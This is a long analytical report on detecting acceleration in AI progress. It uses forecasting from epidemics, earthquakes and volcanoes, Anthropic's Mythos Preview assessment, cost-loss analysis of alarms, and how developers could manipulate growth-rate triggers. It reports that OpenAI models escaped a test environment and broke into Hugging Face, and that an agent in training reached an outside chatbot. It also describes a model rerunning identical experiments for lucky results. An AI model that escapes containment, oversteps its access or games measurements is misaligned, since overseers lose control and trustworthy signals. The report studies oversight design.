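The predicted date is very sensitive to errors. If an analyst fits the line on day 20 and the latest rate is 10% too low, the predicted date moves from day 50 to day 59. If the rate is 10% too high, it moves to day 44. It is also hard to tell from the data whether the curve is a hyperbola. An exponential that rises from 10 earthquakes a day to 25 over the same 30 days passes through 13.6 and 18.4, close to the 12.5 and 16.7 in the table, but it never gives a date.

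Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested the method on 200 simulated sequences of ground movement that all ended in failure on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, every forecast date was too early, right up to the failure. This happened because an ordinary straight-line fit assumes that errors are symmetrical, and errors in the inverse rate are not. If the true rate is four earthquakes a day and the analyst counts two on one day and six on another, the counts are equally far from four, but their inverses, 0.5 and 0.17, are not equally far from 0.25. The way a fit weights its errors changes the forecast, as it does with the rival curves for AI time horizons.

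Bell and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to the original rates, using a statistical model suited to random counts. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. When applied to the earthquakes before the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, both methods predicted the eruption too early, but the new one came much closer. The old one routinely gave a date that had already passed at the time of the forecast.

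### Hindsight and real time

Most of the method's successes are in hindsight, when the analyst knows where the sequence ends. In their laboratory tests on sandstone, Bell and colleagues fitted the last third of each record, and for the first experiment they took the shape of the curve from the whole record. An analyst cannot identify the last third of a sequence that is still going on. Bell and colleagues write that their method still needs testing under truly prospective conditions.

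Studies of past eruptions also leave out accelerations that did not lead to an eruption, so they can't count false alarms. At the Campi Flegrei caldera near Naples, ground movement and earthquakes accelerated unsteadily from 2000 to 2020 without an eruption. *Data analysis of the unsteadily accelerating GPS and seismic records* applies the failure forecast method there but stresses that its forecast dates hold only if the acceleration continues in the same way.

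The method also misses eruptions that follow a quiet spell. According to *Deformation and seismicity decline before the 2021 Fagradalsfjall eruption*, after months of unusual activity at Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull volcano, earthquakes and ground movement declined before an eruption on its side in March 2010, and nobody issued a short-term warning. Even when the signal accelerates, forecast accuracy varies with the type of rock. In *Heterogeneity*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015) broke artificial samples in the laboratory and found that forecasts were far more accurate for uneven material than for uniform material.

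Some volcanologists have turned from extrapolation to pattern recognition. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer model trained to recognise bursts of seismic energy that often come hours or days before an eruption at New Zealand's Whakaari volcano. The model would have warned of four out of five eruptions left out of its training data, with at least four hours' notice of the one that killed visitors in 2019. This is better evidence than a fit to a known eruption, but with only five cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. A later review, *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, concludes that a full forecast of the time, place, size and style of such eruptions isn't currently feasible.

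Volcanologists can therefore treat a predicted date as one piece of evidence, recalculate it as new data arrive, and avoid assuming that a fall in activity means the danger has passed. An AI developer should be similarly careful with a projected date for recursive self-improvement, because it also depends on a trend continuing, and a quarter of slower capability growth would not show that the danger had passed.

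### AI progress beside the three

| | Past events to learn from | Delay compared with doubling time | Cost of a false alarm | Can the measured party influence the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Outbreaks in many countries in 2020 alone | About 3 times (9 days against 3) | Weeks of restrictions | Yes: people change their behaviour, and officials decide whom to test |
| Earthquakes | 1,875 in the 2018 study's records | About a third (5 seconds against 13 to 16, San Francisco example) | From a few seconds under a desk to a reactor shutdown | No |
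| Eruptions | Often only a few at each volcano | Grows without limit as the predicted date approaches | An unnecessary evacuation | No |
| AI progress | One well-studied acceleration, in 2024 | About 1 for detection, about 3 until safeguards are ready | From an extra review to a halt in development | Yes: developers choose what to train for, what to test and when to release |

The AI delay figures are based on the previous section's 4.5 months for detection and 13 months for the whole response, with time horizons doubling every four months. If the doubling time fell to two months, both ratios of delay to doubling time would double.

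By this measure, AI is closest to the epidemic of early 2020. AI develops slowly enough that people can check an alarm before responding, which is impossible in an earthquake. But people learn within a minute or two that an earthquake alert was false, whereas a lockdown or a pause in development, if it works, removes the growth that would have shown whether the alarm was right.

The last column matters most for the choice of signal. Yang and colleagues avoided case counts partly because a change in testing policy could alter them even if the epidemic stayed the same. Similarly, a company can make its progress look slower by postponing a release.

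## Judging an alarm: the Claude Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models, and the company had to decide whether AI had caused the speed-up. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, contains the measurement and the company's reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

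That conclusion did not affect the release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes, and the company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

### How Anthropic measured the bend

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses Epoch AI's method with many more benchmarks. It puts about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, on a single scale. A model counts several times if testers ran it with different settings. The trend line uses only the best setting of each model that beat all earlier Claude models, so it has few points.

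To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend, placing the bend in turn at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. A trigger based only on whether this ratio exceeded 2 would have fired with the later bend but not the earlier one, and Anthropic had no rule for choosing where to put the bend.

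The higher ratio deserves little weight because it depends on two models released 61 days apart. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, the slope between them has a typical error of about 17 points a year, which is more than the old pace itself.

A model's distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. In its documentation for the next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line fitted to eight earlier models, which rises by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of ordinary progress. If scores scatter around the line by 2 points, the typical error in predicting the next score is about 2.5 points, and Mythos Preview would be a little over two typical errors above the prediction. The cumulative-sum rule described earlier, with the settings used there for a jump in level, would have fired on this model alone, because a score 5.8 points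 above the trend adds 3.8 to the running total and the alarm threshold was 3.

Anthropic's error bars for Mythos Preview are wide, but they probably still understate the uncertainty. The company calculated them by refitting all the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the spread of the results. Leaving out a fifth of the benchmarks moves an estimate only about half as much as drawing a completely new set would. The bars should therefore be about twice as wide if Anthropic's benchmarks are a random sample of those it might reasonably have used.

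The scores are uncertain mainly because there are too few hard benchmarks. Most benchmarks in the index are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It used only the tests it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

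Anthropic also refitted the index for each earlier release date using only the data available then, as Edge and Meisenzahl did for the credit gap. This is the right check, because the break at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new Claude model had looked like a break in the trend on its release day. But Anthropic did not publish the refitted ratios, so outsiders cannot count how many earlier models would have given a false alarm. Anthropic also dropped groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the slope ratio held up. It calls the ratio relatively stable in one place, but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes.

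### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated. It uses overall acceleration as a screening test: if progress has not accelerated, AI has probably not sped it up, and if it has, the cause needs investigating. The test can miss AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed, but that weakness did not matter in April because progress had accelerated. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

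The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. If that is right, the bend came from human research rather than from AI speeding up its own development. But interviews are better for tracing a single idea than for measuring help spread across a whole company. If AI let every engineer run experiments a third faster, a key idea might arrive months earlier, but nobody would credit AI with it because a person had thought of it. The interviews also leave out any gains that Anthropic could not identify.

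Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information and refers readers to its account of outside testing. But that account covers tests of what Mythos Preview can do and includes no reviewer's conclusion about what caused the speed-up, so the public has to trust Anthropic on the most important step in the argument.

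Anthropic's argument about timing does not depend on confidential information. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help came from earlier models. Anthropic therefore argues that even if AI caused the bend, the model under assessment was not responsible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this reasoning backward, though it considers the problem minor to moderate. If weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one. Redwood Research is right about the risk, because the timing argument shows only that the evidence points to a different model, and the company has since put a better one to work.

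Another reason came from early claims by Anthropic's staff. In the first weeks of internal use, which began on 24 February, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. These findings are a good reason not to take anecdotes at face value. But the company investigated only claims that AI had done a lot, as it acknowledges, so the exercise could lower its estimate of AI's contribution but not raise it. Outsiders can't check the findings, because Anthropic did not publish the claims or say how many there were.

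Mythos Preview's early contributions also cannot explain the bend, because the model did not help to build itself. The evidence about those contributions and Anthropic's remaining argument, which concerns productivity, are both relevant to whether progress would speed up from then on.

### From a fourfold speed-up of staff to the speed of progress

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The average answer was about fourfold. The company took this seriously but estimated that such a gain would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling progress through productivity alone would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what staff reported.

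Redwood Research doubts both the fourfold figure and the fortyfold one. It objects that "productivity" could mean several things:

- Everyone at the company works four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- The company has four times as many staff, which is worth much less, because some work can't be divided among more people.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This may be worth less again, because people use AI for low-value jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.

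Only a speed-up of everything, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, fits its formula for progress. The formula assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from using more computing power to train models. If staff work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same,

speed of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

A fourfold speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent, 0.55, reflects how much research depends on people's time rather than on experiments. Redwood Research is unsure of this value and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the formula's results for all three values.

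| Exponent | Speed of progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

At the top of the plausible range, a true fourfold speed-up would already have more than doubled progress. Anthropic's figure of 40 times implies an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the range. Redwood Research adds that a public forecasting model from the AI Futures Project would require a speed-up of about eight times. Redwood Research also asks Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it privately.

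But Redwood Research doesn't believe that staff were four times as fast. Its low-confidence guess is 1.55 times, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. In its formula, a 1.55-fold speed-up makes progress only 18% faster. So although Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's argument, its estimate supports the conclusion more strongly than Anthropic's own number does. If Redwood Research came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, its median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding would fall from four years to about 1.3.

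Anthropic's later description of the survey supports these doubts. In an informal poll on the company's Slack, 130 volunteers chose from a fixed set of answers. The question gave a 1.25-times speed-up as an example, which may have influenced the responses. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, partly because people now do different work than they did when models were weaker.

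The pattern continued in the autumn, when staff reported a twelvefold gain. The formula converts that gain into nearly three times the normal pace of progress, whereas METR estimated 1.9 times. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is an average over a year, and the newest model had been in use for only part of it. Even so, it suggests that the staff's answers overstate the kind of speed-up that matters.

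Redwood Research would like a third party to survey or interview employees and managers, asking the same questions at every company. Redwood would rather hear from people who understand the different meanings of productivity than from an unbiased sample of staff. Outsiders could then check the productivity argument, but the result would still depend on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

### The evidence from capability tests

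Anthropic based its decision mainly on its daily experience with Mythos Preview, rather than on any of these four reasons. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic concedes that its basis is hard to show to others.

Anthropic stopped treating a set of automated research tasks as evidence that its models fell short, because Mythos Preview and the models just before it had already passed the main thresholds on them. In one task, Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up of a model-training program with four to eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 a 34-fold one.

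It offered examples of failures instead. When a user asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial, the user had to catch four factual errors. In another case, the model reran identical code in about 160 extra experiments, mostly to get a lucky measurement. These failures make it less plausible that the model could run a research programme alone, but they don't rule out that it could greatly speed up people who check its work.

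Anthropic also asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could, and four gave it an even chance after three more months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic again doubted only the high answers. It suspected that there would be fewer of them if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not do so.

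METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic used their findings in its risk assessment. The most informative outside result in the assessment came from an unnamed partner with an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the project's five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four. They also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly and tested its hypotheses too little. They thought the task was unusually suitable for AI because results were quick to verify.

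This test doesn't help to explain the bend, but it makes Anthropic's argument about timing less reassuring. If Mythos Preview was a much better research assistant than its predecessor, researchers would have more AI help in developing its successors than they had in developing it.

### Applying a rule that ignores causes

Anterola and colleagues applied their harmonized rule, under which a company's progress must run at five times its baseline rate for at least three months, to the scores in Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview scored about 161. Opus 4.6, at 152, was only two months older, so the rule required a comparison with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The rate of progress was therefore

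(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

The baseline is the slope between Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 and was released 357 days later. That slope is 16.4 points a year, and the slope leading up to Mythos Preview is 2.66 times as steep. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 for the ratio to reach five.

The inputs are rough because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart and used two models for the baseline, although their rule calls for a line through a company's earlier scores. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the ratio.

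| Change to the calculation | Pace, points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Baseline of 13.6, from Anthropic's line through eight models | 43.6 | 3.2 |
| Gain 2 points smaller | 38.1 | 2.3 |
| Gain 2 points larger | 49.0 | 3.0 |
| Start from Opus 4.6, ignoring the three-month minimum | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Date Mythos Preview from its first internal use | 63.5 | 3.9 |
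| Put Opus 4.5 on the old trend line | 29 | 1.8 |

Every version of the ratio is well below five, so the verdict under the harmonized rule is the same for all of them. The ratio for internal use is the least reliable of the higher ones because it uses an internal date for Mythos Preview and a public date for Opus 4.5. Dating both models from internal use would be fairer, but Anthropic has not said when its staff began to use Opus 4.5.

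The last row matters more for a twofold rule. If the baseline pace had continued after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released when Opus 4.5 was should have scored about 150. Opus 4.5 scored 145, about 5 points below the trend, unless Anterola and colleagues misread the chart. Measuring growth from a score below the trend counts a return to the trend as acceleration. Starting from 150 instead lowers the ratio to 1.8, close to the 1.86 that Anthropic's bent line gives for a break at the same model. The bent line is less sensitive to a single low score because it uses all the scores. A rule based on two models needs some protection against this error, such as averaging the scores of neighbouring models.

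In most of these calculations, Anthropic's progress was more than twice as fast as the baseline, though the measurement was uncertain. A rule set to trigger at twice the baseline rate, regardless of cause, would therefore probably have fired. Anthropic's rule did not fire, because the company attributed the extra speed to human research.

### What the later models showed

Nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it did not match the restricted Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it, so a casual reader would have thought that progress had returned to normal.

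thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. On that view, the bend was a one-off jump that would not recur unless Anthropic kept building larger models. Anthropic's explanation, a set of human research advances, could be true at the same time, since new methods may be what made a larger model worth building.

But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably done before then. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because only record-setting models count and it scored below Mythos Preview. On the old trend line, no model would have reached Mythos Preview's score until about September. A trigger based on record-setting models could therefore go five months without evidence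 of whether the jump was temporary.

The next releases added little. In May, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more capable than Opus 4.7 but less capable than Mythos Preview, and left its assessment of automated research unchanged. In June, it introduced a new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it probably did not change the trend either.

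The company's conclusions changed only in November.

| Date in 2026 | Subject of the finding | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Progress is above the trend, but because of human research; the model is below the threshold |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | The model is on the old trend and does not advance the frontier |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | The model is below the threshold and does not advance the frontier |
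| August | All models, in the Risk Report | AI has sped up research considerably but has not doubled the pace |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | The model is probably below the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Expected models and the overall pace, in a stock-market filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

These conclusions are not all based on the same test. Anthropic made its threshold harder to cross in July, so the standard met in November was stricter than the one Mythos Preview had failed to meet in April. Anthropic also changed how it used expectations. In April, it gave the threshold's forward-looking nature as a reason not to count a bend that reflected past work. In November, it gave its expectations for future models as a reason to declare the threshold met. The two positions are compatible, because by November the company had seen months of work done with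 Mythos Preview and its successors. But an outsider who followed only the published scores could not have told when the expectation changed.

### Did the bend last?

METR's November estimate is the best test of Anthropic's April one. METR estimated that capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's ratio was 1.86 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, a month later than METR's. That is the earliest of Anthropic's published breakpoints for which both slopes are known. Seven more months of models barely changed the result, but some agreement was to be expected because both estimates include Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

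The later models help show whether the change was lasting. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump of 5.8 points in the middle of the year and progress had otherwise stayed at 13.6 points a year, a line fitted to the whole year would rise by about 22 points, or 1.6 times the old pace. METR's central estimate is higher than 1.6, which favours a lasting change. Its interval starts at 1.5, so a single jump remains possible, though less likely.

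The ratio of 4.3 did not last. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen by almost 40 points between April and November, compared with about 17 at 1.9 times the old pace. The breakpoint with more data gave the better forecast, as expected from the size of the errors.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was right about the cause. METR's view that AI was not the only cause fits Anthropic's interviews. METR also rejected training compute as the cause, which counts against model size as a full explanation. By the autumn, AI was doing much more of the research, so the cause of the faster pace may have changed while the pace stayed about the same. A slope ratio measures only the pace, so it can't detect such a change.

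If a twofold trigger with no condition about causes had fired on 7 April, it would probably not have been a false alarm by the definition used here, because the growth rate seems to have changed, although the true ratio may have been slightly below two. The alarm would have come seven months before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, which is about as long as the company took to build its automated search for flaws in its weapons filters. But if the trigger had led to a halt, Anthropic would have stopped development on the evidence of one unusually good model, over a speed-up that its staff attributed to human research.

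The alarm would also have been easy to cancel by mistake. Opus 4.7 appeared nine days later, on the old trend, and the next two Opus models did not set records. A company under pressure to resume normal work could have called the April reading an outlier, and for several months no published score would have clearly shown otherwise. Anthropic could guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence is enough to cancel an alarm. A smaller model on the old trend should not be enough. It would be safer to wait for the next record-setting model, or for the date in September by which the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level.

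## Deciding what the alarm sets off and what stands beside it

After an alarm, a developer has to choose a response before it knows whether growth has sped up. In the earlier example, with a 38% false-alarm rate and a 10% prior, the chance that the alarm was real was 21%. That may justify a mild response but not a severe one.

### When a response is worth its cost

The rule for when to act on an earthquake alert is known as the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of a response, and L the loss that the response would prevent if the alarm is real. Acting costs C whatever happens, and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is better when

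p > C / L.

Suppose, in invented units, that an acceleration without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and that a halt long enough to build the safeguards would prevent all of that harm but do 40 units of its own. The halt is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 40% chance of being real, so a 21% chance is too low.

An outside review costs far less, say 1 unit, but it prevents no harm by itself, so it is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real accelerations and 10% of false alarms.

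| Result of the review | How often | Chance that the alarm is real | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm the acceleration | 27% | 71% | Halt |
| Reviewers do not confirm it | 73% | 3% | Continue |

Halting at once carries a loss of 40, and ignoring the alarm carries an average loss of 21. Reviewing first carries an average loss of 13.8, made up of 1 for the review, 10.7 for the halts that follow, and 2.1 for the real accelerations that the reviewers miss. These figures support staged responses, in which a weak alarm sets off a step with a small loss and stronger evidence sets off a step with a large one.

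Two different priors lead to the same decision here. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR exercise from August 2025 in which people forecast whether AI's effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave it 8%. With these figures as priors in the same example, the alarm is 37% or 17% likely to be real, so neither would justify an immediate halt. The forecasts are only a loose match for the example's prior, because they concern a tripling of the growth rate over several years.

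A slow review loses much of its value because some harm may become unavoidable during a long wait. METR's assessment of Anthropic took almost three months. In the example, the review stops being worthwhile if more than about 38% of the harm becomes unavoidable while the reviewers work. A developer could therefore restrict the riskiest activity until the review ends.

Anthropic has adopted a restriction that might work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. In the earlier example, where each model lets researchers work 26% faster than the last, this wait would delay progress by about three days. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by 12 to 19 days. If a new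 model doubled the pace of research, the 14-day wait would delay progress by seven days. The delay therefore grows as AI contributes more to research, and applying the wait doesn't require estimating a growth rate.

The result of the cost-loss rule also depends on whose costs and losses are counted. A company pays most of the cost of its own halt, but other people would suffer most of the harm. If the company would bear only a tenth of the 100 units and counts only its own losses, L falls to 10, and no probability justifies spending 40. This is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

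### Stopping at the cheap step

Staging lets a developer take the less disruptive steps without ever reaching a halt, for example by ordering a review, disputing the result and ordering another. The early steps also weaken the case for later ones. If early safeguards would remove half the harm in the example, a halt could prevent only the remaining 50 units, so justifying it would take a probability of at least 80%. That conclusion is right if the safeguards work that well, but the developer usually supplies the estimate of their effectiveness.

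Written reports are a weak defence against this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes mandatory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. thezvi also accuses Anthropic of having written one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

A better defence is to make halting the default. The developer would commit to halting on a set date after the alarm unless outside reviewers had cleared it to continue, so delay would no longer help the company. OpenAI has built a similar default into its computers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task needs permission from a central system before a model can produce output, and if that system fails, the model stops. The system can also stop a task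 within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so nearly all the delay in a halt comes from the time people take to decide.

A default halt also has a drawback, because slow reviewers could stop a company even when the alarm is false. The reviewers would need a deadline and enough access to meet it.

### What to watch besides the growth rate

Other indicators can show whether an alarm warrants a stronger response. They differ in how quickly they change and how easily a developer can alter them.

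| Indicator | Delay | How a developer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate on a capability index | 4.5 months in the running example | Release dates, test settings, choice of baseline |
| Level trigger at a two-month time horizon | One round of testing | Withhold a model, or train it on similar tasks |
| Share of research that AI leads | Short, if the company calculates it monthly | Redefine a task, or what counts as leading it |
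| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Days | Wording of the question, choice of respondents |
| Share of the research budget spent on running AI | One accounting period | Move costs between budgets |

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes the halt at a two-month time horizon, which it says would hopefully leave roughly two years to prepare if the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. Two years may be optimistic, because at that rate a model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure, would reach two months of full-time work (about 330 hours) in 4.4 doublings, or about 15 months. This trigger has no baseline, so a developer has one fewer way to manipulate it.

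The share of research done by AI is a more direct sign of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so these figures are hard for outsiders to check.

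The share of work that AI leads also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic's capability growth is higher, at 1.9, perhaps partly because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up staff are available soonest and disagree most. Cunningham and colleagues list a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, about 4 times in Anthropic's poll, and an eightfold rise in lines of code per Anthropic engineer since 2024. A test of judgement would be harder to inflate than a poll. When Anthropic compared models with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

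Spending may be the best of these indicators, although companies publish few figures on it. A company that spends sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI indicates how much it thinks AI contributes. Inflating that share costs money, and auditors already know how to check accounts. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for the share of any laboratory's research budget spent on running AI, and they ask companies to release them.

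### Is AI progress feeding itself yet?

A growth-rate trigger can show that progress is faster, but the response should also depend on whether the acceleration will continue without help. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

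return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. The paper assumes that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, because a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point has to make research about 15% more productive.

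The paper's rough estimate is a 9% gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive between those two models, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Redwood Research's formula, research becomes only 2.15 times as fast, and the gain falls to under 5% per point.

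The 15% line assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but one estimate in the paper's survey of the evidence is tenfold. Using that estimate in the formula lowers the line to about 7%, which would put the 9% estimate above it and leave the 5% estimate below. Both estimates are also averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon. A developer would learn more by measuring this gain for every new model than by relying on a single estimate.

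A real acceleration can also fade. Suppose that training has two stages of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same stage cuts the total only to 1.01, a further gain of 9%. A trigger could correctly fire during such a spurt, and the pace could fall back a few months later.

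### How a developer can change the signal

A short delay in releasing a model can lower the measured growth rate. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues found a gain of 16 points in 134 days, which is 2.66 times the baseline rate. If a trigger had been set at twice the baseline rate, Anthropic could have stayed below it by postponing the release by 45 days, without changing anything inside the company.

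Weaker test settings, such as less computation per answer, would also have brought the ratio below 2 if they had lowered Mythos Preview's score by a little over 4 points. A baseline of 22 points a year instead of 16.4 would have had the same effect, and a company could get that baseline by choosing a period when its own models improved faster. Each of these choices could have an innocent explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did.

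Developers sometimes want their progress to look fast, because that attracts customers and investors. Even a pause can be good publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

Outside measurement would remove much of this leeway. An evaluator would need to know when each model finished training, including unreleased models, and would have to run the tests itself with settings chosen beforehand. The company would also have to keep its old models available so the evaluator could re-measure the baseline whenever the tests changed. Competition is another reason for outside measurement. According to Anterola and colleagues, if nobody can audit the thresholds, a company with a weak one can claim to be as safe as its rivals, which puts pressure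 on them to weaken theirs.

Amodei wants the law to require something similar. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), his proposals include risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, testing by government agencies or licensed independent bodies, and a regulator with the power to ban a release. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have the same access as employees. thezvi objects that in practice companies have given evaluators less access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators need to see unreleased models or training dates to detect a postponed release.

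### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or restricted their work during 2026, which makes it possible to check what actually moves a developer to act.

| When | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model's skill at finding and exploiting security holes |
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training efforts | A break-in by its own models, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity |
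| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot |
| Autumn | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
| Autumn | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic holds back general release of new advanced models | Safeguards need to catch up |
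| November | Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait | A small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement |

None of the stated reasons is a measured growth rate. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents and a trigger based on capability level. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the August pause to an escape of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra.

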